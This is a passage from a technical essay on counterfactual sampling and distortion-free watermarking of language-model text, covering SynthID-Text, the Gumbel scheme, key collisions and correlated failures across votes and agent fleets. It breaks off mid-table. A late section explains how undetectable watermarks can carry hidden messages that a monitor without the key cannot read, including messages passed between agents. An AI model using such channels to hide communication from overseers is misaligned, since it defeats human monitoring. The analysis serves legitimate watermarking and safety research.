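| Steering toward honesty | Llama 3 8B | Activations | 0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B | Weights | 0 |

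Only the three steering rows are inference-time interventions. MEMIT, a method for editing facts, was the most precise, with a normalized edit distance of 10–15% between original and counterfactual. That distance is roughly the share of the text that would have to change to turn one into the other. The paper plots the distances for steering and instruction tuning but doesn't give figures. The honesty result may reflect instruction tuning as well as steering, because the steered model the researchers downloaded is, judging by its name, a version of the instruction-tuned Llama.

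A second test used 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, the Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactuals and still in Paris in 45.4%. The 54.6% figure probably understates how well the edit worked, because all 75 sentences came from draws that had favored "Paris" and the replay reused those draws.

Other details changed along with the city. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as side effects of the edit or as spurious associations in the model. But a pope is a more plausible founder in Rome than in Paris, so a consistent model should make some of these changes once the city has changed.

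### One early change or many

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that common interventions have considerable side effects. They also note that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly. One changed word near the start of a sentence can change all the words after it, so it matters how much of the edit distance comes from this accumulation.

A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose each token has a chance $\varepsilon$ of changing while the text so far is still the same, and everything after the first change is different. The average share of an $n$-token continuation that differs is

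$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

For 25 tokens and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this average is 12%, and 78% of continuations don't change. Both numbers are close to the MEMIT results. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the average is 67%, and only 7% of continuations are unchanged. The calculation is rough, since rewritten sentences still share some letters with the originals, but it shows that an edit distance of 12% may reflect a change in about one token choice in a hundred.

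The noise can also become misaligned, because the method assigns it by position in the text. If the altered model uses one extra word, every later word receives the noise originally used for the word after it. Two sentences that started with the same meaning can then continue differently.

Feeding the recovered noise back into the original model reproduces the original sentence by construction, so the edit distance without an intervention is close to zero, especially in the 32-bit precision that the researchers used. Any larger difference must come from the intervention. The edit distance is therefore good evidence that an intervention changes unrelated text, but it is a poor measure of how much the intervention changes the model.

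Teacher forcing separates the two by having both models read the same fixed text. The evaluator compares their predictions at each position, so an early change can't affect later ones. Almeida Felicio (2026) did this with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. The share of positions where the most likely token changed closely tracked the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. Most of these copies had altered weights, but one of the nine types of change left the weights alone and stored the model's running memory of the text in fewer bits.

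The limits on agreement give a similar conversion for sampled text. If each token has a 1% chance of changing under shared Gumbel noise, the average total variation distance is between 0.5% and 1%.

Ravfogel and colleagues used old models, GPT2-XL from 2019 and Llama 3 from 2024. Later work has mostly put the recovered noise to other uses. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rewrite student essays to a higher or lower score while keeping them close to the original. The method multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor $\beta$, and larger values keep the new text closer to the old. Average similarity, defined as one minus the normalized edit distance, was 0.39 on one set of student writing and 0.48 on another. Replayed noise therefore preserves only part of the wording once the prompt has changed, even when similarity is the goal.

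### Changes that averages hide

An intervention can have opposite effects on different prompts. If it raises the refusal rate from 20% to 40% on medical questions and lowers it from 40% to 20% on questions about weapons, the overall rate on a test with equal numbers of both will be 30% before and after. Unlike the swap in the opening example, this change is visible in the distribution for each prompt, so an evaluator can find it without coupling by looking at the prompts separately.

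Chatzi and colleagues found a milder case when they had Llama 3 8B invent census records. The men and women in the records had exactly the same median income. They then changed each person's sex, reused the noise and regenerated the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the two original medians would have missed this effect, although the experiment changed the text rather than the model.

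Benchmark accuracy can hide changes in the same way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways of storing a model's numbers in fewer bits on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the method with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused negligible flips.

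The flips cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, which therefore change more often. This offsets the fact that, on a four-choice question, a disturbance has three ways to spoil a right answer and only one way to fix a wrong one. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

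Suppose such a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It then loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, it gains 18, so accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 58.8%, although 48 answers switch between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third of the changed answers become right, which brings the gains and losses even closer.

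This count of flips leaves out wrong answers that change to other wrong answers. Including them would raise the count on MMLU by 43%. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can also miss changes because it averages log-probabilities, and increases on some tokens can offset decreases on others.

A count of flips also needs a noise floor. Almeida Felicio found that in BF16, the two leading tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps. Rounding or an arbitrary rule decides which token is chosen at those steps. In a study described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those caused by changing the engine, restarting it or changing the batch.

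### When a single answer matters

Individual flips don't affect an estimate of how often a model will cause harm, as long as the distribution for each prompt stays the same. The model in the opening example is no more or less dangerous after the swap. Individual answers do matter when someone has to explain a particular response, or when software depends on exact agreement, as a cache of earlier outputs or a regression test does.

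Suppose investigators are examining a harmful response from a steered model. The steered model responds harmfully to the same prompt 2% of the time, and the base model does so 1% of the time. In 10,000 runs, that is 200 harmful responses with steering and 100 without. At most 100 of the 200 random draws that led to harm with steering could also have led to harm without it, so at least half of the 200 harmful responses depended on steering. With an unfavorable sampler, all of them could have. The rates alone can't narrow this range or show whether the response under investigation depended on steering.

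If the operator logged the generator's state, the investigator can replay the same draw on the base model to see what that model would have written. Without the log, an investigator who knows that the server used Gumbel noise can infer many sets of noise that could plausibly have produced the harmful response, run the base model on each and report how often the harm recurs. If the server used inverse sampling, the same procedure could give a misleading answer.

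Even when the random noise is replayed correctly, the same token can stand for a different action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes "2" more likely again, although the cautious choice is now 1 or 3. The paper's method compares the meaning of actions, such as whether they are cautious, instead of the tokens. When the prompt and the menu stay fixed and only the model changes, "2" means the same thing in both runs. In a longer task, the two runs can reach different menus after their first different choice, so an investigator then has to compare the agent's actions as well as its tokens.

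## The same distribution for a single response

A watermark on the sampling noise replaces the random draw, so it can't give the same answer from the same draw. Its designers aim instead for the same distribution, in which each response is as likely as it was under the base model. A watermark with this property is called distortion-free, but the term can apply to single tokens or to whole responses, and a scheme can be distortion-free for every token and still distort a whole response.

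### The average over keys

Let $c$ be a context, meaning the prompt and the text so far, and let $\mathbb{E}_k$ stand for an average over randomly chosen keys. A watermark is distortion-free at the token level if, for every context and every token $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}_k[Q_k(w \mid c)] = P(w \mid c).$$

It is distortion-free at the response level if, for every prompt $x$ and every complete response $y$,

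$$\mathbb{E}_k[Q_k(y \mid x)] = P(y \mid x).$$

Neither equation constrains the distribution of responses under a single key. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) treats generation as a fixed function of the prompt and the key, so the probability of a response is the share of keys that produce it. For a given prompt and key, one response has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. If the base model refuses a request half the time, half the keys always produce a refusal and the other half never do.

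The guarantee is still useful to an operator with only one key, because in many schemes the noise also depends on the recent text. Over many different prompts, one key supplies numbers that behave like fresh random ones, so the overall refusal rate is close to the base model's. Repeating a single prompt gives no such averaging. The scheme from Kuditipudi and colleagues starts each response at a random point in a long key, so that a repeated prompt doesn't return the same text every time.

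In practice, "equal" usually also means "equal as far as anyone can compute". *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking, distinguishes statistical distortion-freeness from a computational version, which requires only that no efficient algorithm, given one response and access to the base model, can tell whether the response has a watermark. A scheme that stretches a short key into pseudorandom numbers can achieve only the computational version. With a 128-bit key, a deterministic scheme can write at most $2^{128}$ different responses to a prompt. A 300-token response with two equally likely options at each token has $2^{300}$ versions, so the scheme makes nearly all of them impossible. But detecting this would mean trying an infeasible number of keys.

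### The Gumbel scheme

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the Gumbel scheme in 2022. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *MARKMYWORDS*, a benchmark for watermarks, call it the exponential scheme. It chooses each token in three steps:

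1. It combines the key with the last few tokens to make a seed.
2. From the seed, it computes a pseudorandom number $u_w$ between 0 and 1 for every token $w$ in the vocabulary.
3. It picks the token with the highest value of $\log(u_w)/P(w)$.

This is the Gumbel-max trick in another form, with only the source of the noise changed. Computing the noise $G_w$ from $u_w$ and ranking tokens by $\log P(w) + G_w$ gives the same order.

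If the key gives "overcast" 0.5 and "grey" 0.8, the two values are −0.99 and −0.74, and "grey" wins. It wins every time this key meets this context. To see what happens across keys, note that "overcast" wins whenever $u_{\text{grey}}$ is below $u_{\text{overcast}}^{3/7}$. Since $u_{\text{grey}}$ is uniform, the chance of that is $u_{\text{overcast}}^{3/7}$ itself, and averaging over $u_{\text{overcast}}$ gives

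$$\int_0^1 u^{3/7}\,du = \frac{1}{1 + 3/7} = 0.7.$$

The trace is a correlation between the chosen words and the key's numbers. A token usually needs a high $u_w$ to win, and an unlikely token needs a higher one. The winner's number averages $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, which gives 0.59 when "overcast" wins and 0.77 when "grey" does. The overall average is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for words chosen without the key.

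*MirrorMark* (2026) describes a detector that recomputes these numbers from the text and checks whether they are higher than expected. It needs the key but not the model. After 100 choices like this one, an average of 0.64 is nearly five standard errors above 0.5. A near-certain token barely raises the average, which is 0.517 for "Paris" at 93.4%.

### Tournaments and red-green lists

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for Gemini, chooses each word through a knockout tournament. In the simplest version, with one layer and two competitors, the sampler draws two candidates from the model's distribution. The key gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The candidate with the higher score becomes the next word, and the sampler breaks ties with a fair coin flip.

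If only "overcast" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. When the scores are equal, the tournament leaves the probability of "overcast" at 0.7.

A red-green watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a bonus to the logits of the tokens that the key marks green, about half the vocabulary. The table shows the probability of "overcast" under each scheme. For the red-green watermark, the bonus is 2 and a high score means that the word is green. The four combinations are equally likely.

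| Scores | Tournament, two competitors | Tournament, three competitors | Red-green, bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "overcast" high, "grey" low | 0.910 | 0.973 | 0.945 |
| "overcast" low, "grey" high | 0.490 | 0.343 | 0.240 |
| Both high | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Both low | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Average over keys | 0.700 | 0.679 | 0.646 |
| Chance that the chosen word has a high score | 60.5% | 65.8% | 67.6% |

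With two competitors, the key moves the probability up or down by the same amount, 0.21. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the general formula. If $p(w)$ is a token's probability before a layer and $g(w)$ its score, the probability after the layer is

$$p'(w) = p(w)\,\bigl(1 + g(w) - r\bigr), \qquad r = \sum_v p(v)\,g(v).$$

Over random keys, $g(w)$ and $r$ both average one half, so the factor in brackets averages 1 and no token gains or loses.

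Each further layer uses new scores. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the SynthID theorem that the average stays exact for any number of layers. A literal 30-layer tournament would need $2^{30}$ candidates, more than a billion, for every token, but applying the formula 30 times gives the same distribution. According to *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026), the formula maximizes the expected score at each layer, minus a penalty for moving away from the previous distribution.

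Adding a third competitor changes the average chances of winning. It gives the high-scoring word another chance to appear among the candidates, which helps a rare word more than a common one. When only "grey" scores 1, its chance of winning rises from 51% to 65.7%. When only "overcast" scores 1, its chance rises from 91% to 97.3%. "Grey" gains more, so the average chance for "overcast" falls below 0.7.

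The red-green watermark distorts the distribution because equal changes in a logit produce unequal changes in probability. A bonus of 2 multiplies a word's odds by about 7.4. If "overcast" starts with a probability of 0.7, that probability rises by 24.5 percentage points when "overcast" gets the bonus and falls by 46 when "grey" gets it. If the two words were equally likely, the changes would cancel and the average would be exactly 0.5, so a test that used only evenly balanced choices would show no distortion in either scheme.

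The distortion gives these schemes a stronger signal, as the last row of the table shows. Dathathri and colleagues offer the tournament with more than two competitors for cases where detection matters more than quality.

### When a context repeats

The token-level average assumes new noise at each step. SynthID-Text and the Gumbel scheme compute the noise from the key and the last few tokens, so they reuse the same noise when those tokens recur.

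Suppose the words "today was cold and" occur twice in a story, and the model again gives "overcast" probability 0.7 and "grey" probability 0.3. The base model writes "overcast" both times with probability 0.49, "grey" both times with probability 0.09, and one of each with probability 0.42. The Gumbel scheme reuses its noise, so it repeats its choice. It writes "overcast" twice with probability 0.7 and "grey" twice with probability 0.3, and never one of each. At either place alone, "overcast" still appears 70% of the time.

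The tournament has a smaller effect, because the key fixes the scores but the software draws new candidates each time. One layer raises the chance of getting "overcast" both times from 49% to 51%, and two layers raise it to 53%. The chance approaches the Gumbel scheme's 70% as more layers are added.

When a scheme computes noise from recent tokens, repetition can cause more repetition, because a repeated word can recreate the context that produced it. Kuditipudi and colleagues found excessive repetition in text from such schemes. The bias is easy to notice in their example of a prompt asking for a list of 20 movies, where similar text can precede every item.

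A stricter definition, applied to each token, would rule out this problem. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) requires each token, given the text already generated, to have the same probability as under the model. If this holds at every step, the token probabilities multiply to the model's probability for the whole response, so the response-level equation also holds. The Gumbel scheme fails this requirement at the second "today was cold and". If "grey" followed the first, it follows the second with probability 1, although the model gives it 0.3. In the paper's basic scheme, the detector counts a repeated stretch of text only once. This protects the detection statistics, but the generator still reuses the noise.

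SynthID-Text fixes the generator with repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used in the response. If the current context is not on the list, the software applies the watermark and adds the context to the list; otherwise, it samples with ordinary random numbers. Each choice then uses noise that has not been used earlier in the response, so each token has the model's probability given everything before it. In the example, the chance of a double "overcast" returns to 49%.

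The masked tokens carry no signal, so repetitive text is harder to detect. The software can also store contexts from the last $K$ responses, which extends the guarantee to $K$ responses jointly but leaves more tokens unmarked. Kuditipudi and colleagues tie the noise to a token's position in the response instead of its context. Their equation holds exactly if the key sequence is at least as long as the response.

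### SynthID-Text on trial in 2024

For most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used 30 layers and two competitors. They set $K$ to 1, so the software cleared its list of contexts after each response. This configuration is distortion-free for a single response. They found no significant difference between the watermarked and unwatermarked models in perplexity or on standard benchmarks.

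They also asked people to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions that called for an explanation. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. The raters saw the two versions side by side and judged their grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference on any of the five. If each question had yielded one clear preference, the 95% confidence interval around an even split would be about ±1.8 percentage points, so a real preference of 51 to 49 could easily go undetected.

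In the live Gemini test, a random fraction of queries went to a watermarked model and an equal number went to the ordinary one. The watermarked model had a very slightly higher thumbs-up rate and a very slightly lower thumbs-down rate. Both rates were shares of all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they add up to 100% and the two differences amount to one comparison.

The comparison can rule out smaller differences if users rated more responses. Suppose 70% of ratings were thumbs up. If users had rated all 20 million responses, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±0.04 percentage points. If they rated 1%, it would be about ±0.4 points. Either interval would exclude a large loss of quality, and the theorem gives a good reason to expect no loss.

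The theorem covers one response at a time. With $K = 1$, the next response can contain the same contexts and get the same noise, which explains why responses vary less from one another, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. The Gumbel scheme, which they ran with the same masking, reduced diversity more than SynthID-Text did at a given level of detectability.

### Deployment since then

A European Union requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect on August 2, 2026. About 190 organizations, including Anthropic, had signed the accompanying code of practice by then. Anthropic announced that month that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that support the watermark on the company's own products and through cloud partners.

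Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or truncation settings. Someone who evaluates one of those models at a low temperature may therefore be testing it without the watermark that users get at the default setting.

Anthropic reports that internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but gives no figures. Its other evidence is Google's live test and human ratings from 2024, which come from other models but are relevant because the method is closely related. Anthropic's explanation that the watermark changes only the source of randomness suggests that each token's distribution stays the same. A guarantee for the whole response also depends on how many competitors the tournament has and what happens when a context repeats, and Anthropic doesn't state either.

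Some users objected anyway. Uuk (2026) reports that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. Uuk wrote this in *The Watermarking Era*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

### Whether quality needs exact equality

Piet and colleagues argue that a watermark doesn't need to preserve the distribution of a single response exactly, at least for ordinary prose. They tried more than 1,200 combinations of schemes and settings on book reports, short stories and fake news articles, and had a language model rate the results. The red-green watermark, which distorts every uneven choice, could keep the loss of rated quality within 1%. At temperatures up to 0.7, it was also the easiest to detect, needing about 50 to 60 tokens. They also consider secrecy a weak reason to require an identical distribution, because someone who wants to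 remove a watermark can paraphrase the text without first proving that the watermark is there.

The researchers selected their best settings at those temperatures because rated quality held up, and these settings added 5 to the green tokens' logits, far more than the 2 in the "overcast" example. A large change in word choice can therefore leave an essay's rating almost unchanged. This supports the argument about quality, but it also makes such ratings a poor test of whether the distribution has changed.

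Zhao and colleagues reply that experiments cover only the prompts researchers tried, and that the quality score may be biased. A proof of distortion-freeness applies to every prompt. They add that developers run very costly quality tests on production models before release, and that SynthID's is the only watermarking study that came close to that scale.

Piet and colleagues' results on stricter tasks support this reply. On multiple-choice questions, the red-green watermark caused 5–10% more mistakes with Llama 2 and 2–7% more with Mistral, while other schemes caused no increase. On 300 programming problems, Llama 3 8B passed 17.5% of the tests without a watermark and 11% with the red-green one. The logit bonus may explain these drops. If the right token has probability 0.99 and one wrong token has the rest, a bonus of 2 lowers the right token's average probability to 0.977, which more than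 doubles the chance of an error. Such errors matter more in a program than in a story, because a single wrong bracket can stop the program from running.

The Gumbel scheme did almost as badly on code, with 11.5%, even though it is distortion-free at the token level. Repetition is a likely cause, because Piet and colleagues computed the noise from the last three tokens and code often repeats short sequences. Anthropic writes that its watermark has a negligible effect on code because it acts only where the choice of token is arbitrary. For a single token, this follows from the formula, because a tournament layer moves a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.01 in either direction. The effect on a whole program also depends on how the software handles repeated contexts.

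Only the schemes that took their noise from a fixed key sequence, as Kuditipudi and colleagues do, passed as many tests as the unwatermarked model, and only when the sequence had about 16 or more numbers. The most efficient of these left a detectable watermark in 28% of the programs at temperature 1 and failed to watermark them at lower temperatures.

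## The same behavior across many responses

A watermark can leave the distribution of each response unchanged and still make the responses depend on one another. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, give an extreme case. Their base model outputs every bit string of a given length with equal probability. The watermark picks one of these strings at random as its key and returns it for every request. Averaged over keys, each string is as likely as before, so the scheme is distortion-free at the response level. But all responses under one key are identical, whereas two ten-bit responses from the base model would match only one time in 1,024.

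With a fixed key, the Gumbel scheme likewise gives the same response to a prompt every time. Kuditipudi and colleagues use a random starting point, but this only reduces the repetition, because a key of 10,000 numbers still allows at most 10,000 responses to a prompt. Golowich and Moitra note that the first repeat should come after about 100 requests, roughly the square root of the number of possible responses.

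### Votes, fleets and retries

The distribution of one response determines how often a single answer is wrong. When a system combines several answers, its reliability also depends on whether those answers share a random draw.

Developers often send a model the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 20% of the time. With five independent draws, the chance that at least three are wrong is

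$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.2)^j(0.8)^{5-j} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 5.8\%.$$

If all five voters share a draw, they all cast the same vote, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. With 15 voters, the error rate falls to 0.4% if their draws are independent but stays at 20% if they share one.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent carry out the same task, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a destructive failure. On average, one copy fails, whether or not the copies share the same random draw.

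| Outcome | Independent draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five voters is wrong | 5.8% | 20% |
| Average number of failures among 1,000 agents | 1 | 1 |
| No agent fails | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more agents fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 agents fail | practically never | 1 in 1,000 |

The average is enough if each failure does a fixed amount of damage and the damage adds up. An operator who can repair a few failures a day but not 1,000 at once, or who relies on some copies to take over from others, also needs to know whether the copies fail together. Testing single agents wouldn't show this, however long the testing went on.

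A shared draw can also make a system safer. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times with independent draws has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. With a shared draw, every attempt returns the same response, so the chance stays at 1%. The expected number of harmful answers is the same in both cases, but if the shared draw produces an answer, everyone who sends that prompt gets it every time. Ordinary users who retry a prompt after a poor answer also get the same answer again.

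Agents with different prompts fall between these two extremes. Their next-token distributions differ, so they often choose different words even when they share noise, and their failures are only partly correlated.

### Three levels and a collision

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, separate three levels of distortion-freeness. Step-wise and weak distortion-freeness correspond to the token-level and response-level equations given earlier. A strongly distortion-free watermark preserves the joint distribution of any number of responses $N$:

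$$\mathbb{E}_k\Bigl[\prod_{i=1}^{N} Q_k(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)})\Bigr] = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}).$$

The ten-bit example satisfies this for $N = 1$ but not for $N = 2$, because the chance of getting one particular string twice is 1 in 1,024 when it should be about 1 in a million.

The failure occurs when a watermark uses the same seed twice, which Wu and colleagues call a key collision. Depending on the scheme, the seed combines the secret key with the last few tokens, the token's position or a place in a fixed list. Seeds based on position repeat soonest, because the first token of every response has the same seed. Seeds based on the last four tokens have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible values for a vocabulary of 50,000, but sending the same prompt twice is enough to repeat one.

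Wu and colleagues prove that no watermark can be strongly distortion-free when seeds collide. A short calculation shows why. Suppose two responses reach the same context with the same seed, and let $Q_k(w)$ be the probability of token $w$ under key $k$. Averaged over keys, the chance that both responses choose $w$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_k[Q_k(w)^2] = P(w)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_k(Q_k(w)).$$

The base model's value is $P(w)^2$. The two agree only if the variance is zero, meaning every key gives $w$ its original probability. A detector cannot detect a key that changes no probabilities. In the "overcast" example, where $P(w)$ is 0.7, the variance is 0.022 for one tournament layer of SynthID-Text and 0.21 for the Gumbel scheme. Adding $P(w)^2 = 0.49$ to each gives the 51% and 70% chances, described earlier, of getting "overcast" twice.

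The researchers measure a key's effect on a token by the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q_k$, averaged over keys. For the Gumbel scheme and for inverse sampling, this average equals $1 - \sum_w P(w)^2$. It is 0.42 when the model is choosing between "overcast" and "grey", and 0.13 for the France prompt, where the model nearly always picks "Paris". Collisions therefore matter most where the model is least certain, such as in borderline decisions about whether to refuse.

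An operator could avoid collisions by using many secret keys, but Wu and colleagues reject this because the detector would have to try them all, which makes false positives more likely. If a test with one key wrongly flags human text with probability $p_0$, then testing $M$ keys does so with probability $1 - (1 - p_0)^M$. For $p_0$ = 0.1%, that is 9.5% with 100 keys and nearly 100% with 10,000.

This calculation, however, keeps the detection threshold fixed. An operator with 10,000 keys could set a stricter threshold, at which each key wrongly flags text only once in 10 million cases, bringing the total back to 0.1%. This would require longer passages, but not impossibly long ones, because chance matches become exponentially rarer as text gets longer. The detector would do 10,000 times as much work, but if five voters were randomly assigned keys, the chance that any two shared one would be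 only 0.1%. The theorem on false positives therefore shows that extra keys have a drawback, but it doesn't show that collisions are inevitable. The researchers accept that their result might not apply to a method with an unlimited supply of seeds.

### A hundred responses that amount to one

To measure the effect of collisions, Wu and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they averaged a quality score over the responses with a watermark and over those without, then took the absolute difference between the two averages. They also compared two runs of the unwatermarked model to get a noise floor. Alongside the existing schemes, they tested their own beta-watermark, which uses the key to order the vocabulary and then moves probability from the first half of the distribution to the second. Its parameter $\beta$ ranges from 0, which shifts the most probability,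 to 0.5, which shifts none.

| Method | Difference in perplexity, summaries | Difference in BLEU, translations | Texts detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark (noise floor) | 0.30 | 0.77 | – |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 89% |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 95% |
| Inverse sampling | 1.78 | 5.54 | – |
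| Gumbel scheme | 1.89 | 5.64 | – |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The detection rates come from a separate text-generation task.

A loss of variety explains the large differences in the last two rows better than a drop in text quality does, although Wu and colleagues describe them as a bias in performance. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one response's score. The average of 100 independent responses has a standard deviation of $\sigma/10$, so two such averages typically differ by about $0.14\sigma$. If the 100 watermarked responses are all copies of one draw, their average varies as much as a single response does, and the typical difference is about $1.0\sigma$, or 7.1 times as large. In the table, the Gumbel scheme's differences are 6.2 and 7.3 times the noise floor, which is about what one would expect from a single response of normal quality repeated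 100 times.

The beta-watermark stays close to the noise floor because it keeps some true randomness in every draw. Setting $\beta$ to 0.3 nearly eliminates the excess difference, but the detector then misses 59% of watermarked texts.

### Undetectable watermarks

The cryptographers Christ, Gunn and Zamir proposed a criterion that covers many responses at once. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the base model, even after sending it as many prompts of its choice as it has time for. Write $A^P$ for the verdict of such an algorithm when it queries the base model and $A^{Q_k}$ for its verdict when it queries the watermarked one, with 1 meaning "watermarked". The requirement is that

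$$\bigl|\Pr[A^{P} = 1] - \Pr[A^{Q_k} = 1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where the second probability is also over the choice of key. The security parameter $\lambda$ can be thought of as the key's length. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$, and the allowed difference, $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$, shrinks faster than one over any such power.

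This criterion rules out the failures in the voting and fleet examples. If a watermark raised the error of a five-way vote from 5.8% to 20%, an algorithm could hold the vote a few hundred times, count the errors and identify the watermark. A watermark that changed the results of any other efficient use of the output could be identified in the same way. Golowich and Moitra make this their main argument for the criterion. Developers add many features to a model, each of which may degrade it slightly, and an undetectable watermark can account for only a negligible part of the total.

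The impossibility result seems to exclude such a scheme. Wu and colleagues list the one by Christ, Gunn and Zamir among those that fail, because they class it as taking its seeds from token positions. Golowich and Moitra instead describe it as computing each seed from a stretch of preceding text, whose length varies so that it always contains enough randomness. On that description, seeds can still collide, but too rarely to matter.

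The software can derive the seed from the response itself. It begins with true random numbers and measures how improbable the text has become. Each token adds $-\log_2 P$ bits, where $P$ is the token's probability, so a choice between two equally likely words adds 1 bit, while "Paris" at 93.4% adds 0.1. Once the total reaches a target of $b$ bits, the software combines that stretch of text with the key to seed the tokens that follow. Any stretch that meets the target has a probability of at most $2^{-b}$, so the chance that two responses to the same prompt share a seed is also at most $2^{-b}$. Among $N$ responses, the chance that any two share a seed is at most about $N^2/2^{b+1}$. For a trillion responses and $b = 128$, that is roughly 1 in 700 trillion.

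Short and predictable responses carry no watermark under this method, because they never reach the target. At 1 bit per token, a target of 128 bits takes 128 tokens. Edits are also a problem, because changing a word in the opening stretch destroys the seed. The red-green watermark's software documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes the same trade-off, in which computing the seed from a very long context makes the watermark nearly undetectable but easier to remove by paraphrasing.

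Golowich and Moitra reduce this second drawback with a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The software uses the code to generate a new sequence for each response and guides the sampling with it. The detector can recognize the sequence even after a constant fraction of the tokens have been inserted, deleted or replaced. One key can produce a practically unlimited number of these sequences, a solution that Wu and colleagues left open. The guarantee depends on a standard type of cryptographic assumption, a vocabulary that grows with $\lambda$, and text with enough randomness throughout.

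Undetectability isn't strictly stronger than distortion-freeness. As Golowich and Moitra point out, an undetectable scheme may alter the distribution of even a single response, as long as no efficient algorithm can detect the change.

### Information that only a key holder can read

The definition requires only that observers without the key can't detect the watermark. Someone with the key can recognize the watermarked text, which is the watermark's purpose, so for them the output has changed a great deal. A company that uses the key to keep watermarked text out of its training data will treat the watermarked model's output differently from the original model's.

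The watermark can also carry a message. An operator with two keys can mark a response with the first to send a 0 or with the second to send a 1. Someone without the keys can't distinguish either kind of response from the base model's, and so can't distinguish the two kinds from each other. The operator can send more bits by repeating this over successive sections of a long text, and 33 bits are enough to identify any one of 8 billion people. An operator could therefore hide the user's identity in long responses, and the user would have no practical way to find out. Golowich and Moitra cite work by Zamir, and by Christ and Gunn, that applies these techniques to steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text.

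The amount of hidden information can't exceed the randomness in the response. The first token after "The capital of France is" has room for about 0.4 bits on average, while a 1,000-token essay may have room for hundreds. A proof of undetectability doesn't support a safety argument that relies on reading a model's output, for example to check that two agents aren't passing messages, because the proof implies that a reader without the key would miss such messages.

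### Watermarks that changed refusals

In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested whether watermarks affect a model's safety training. They applied the red-green watermark and the Gumbel scheme to four small chat models at temperature 1. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and unsafe answers with 3,819 harmful prompts from five collections. They used another 680 prompts to count over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones). GPT-4o-mini judged truthfulness and safety.

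| Model | Over-refusals, red-green | Over-refusals, Gumbel | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
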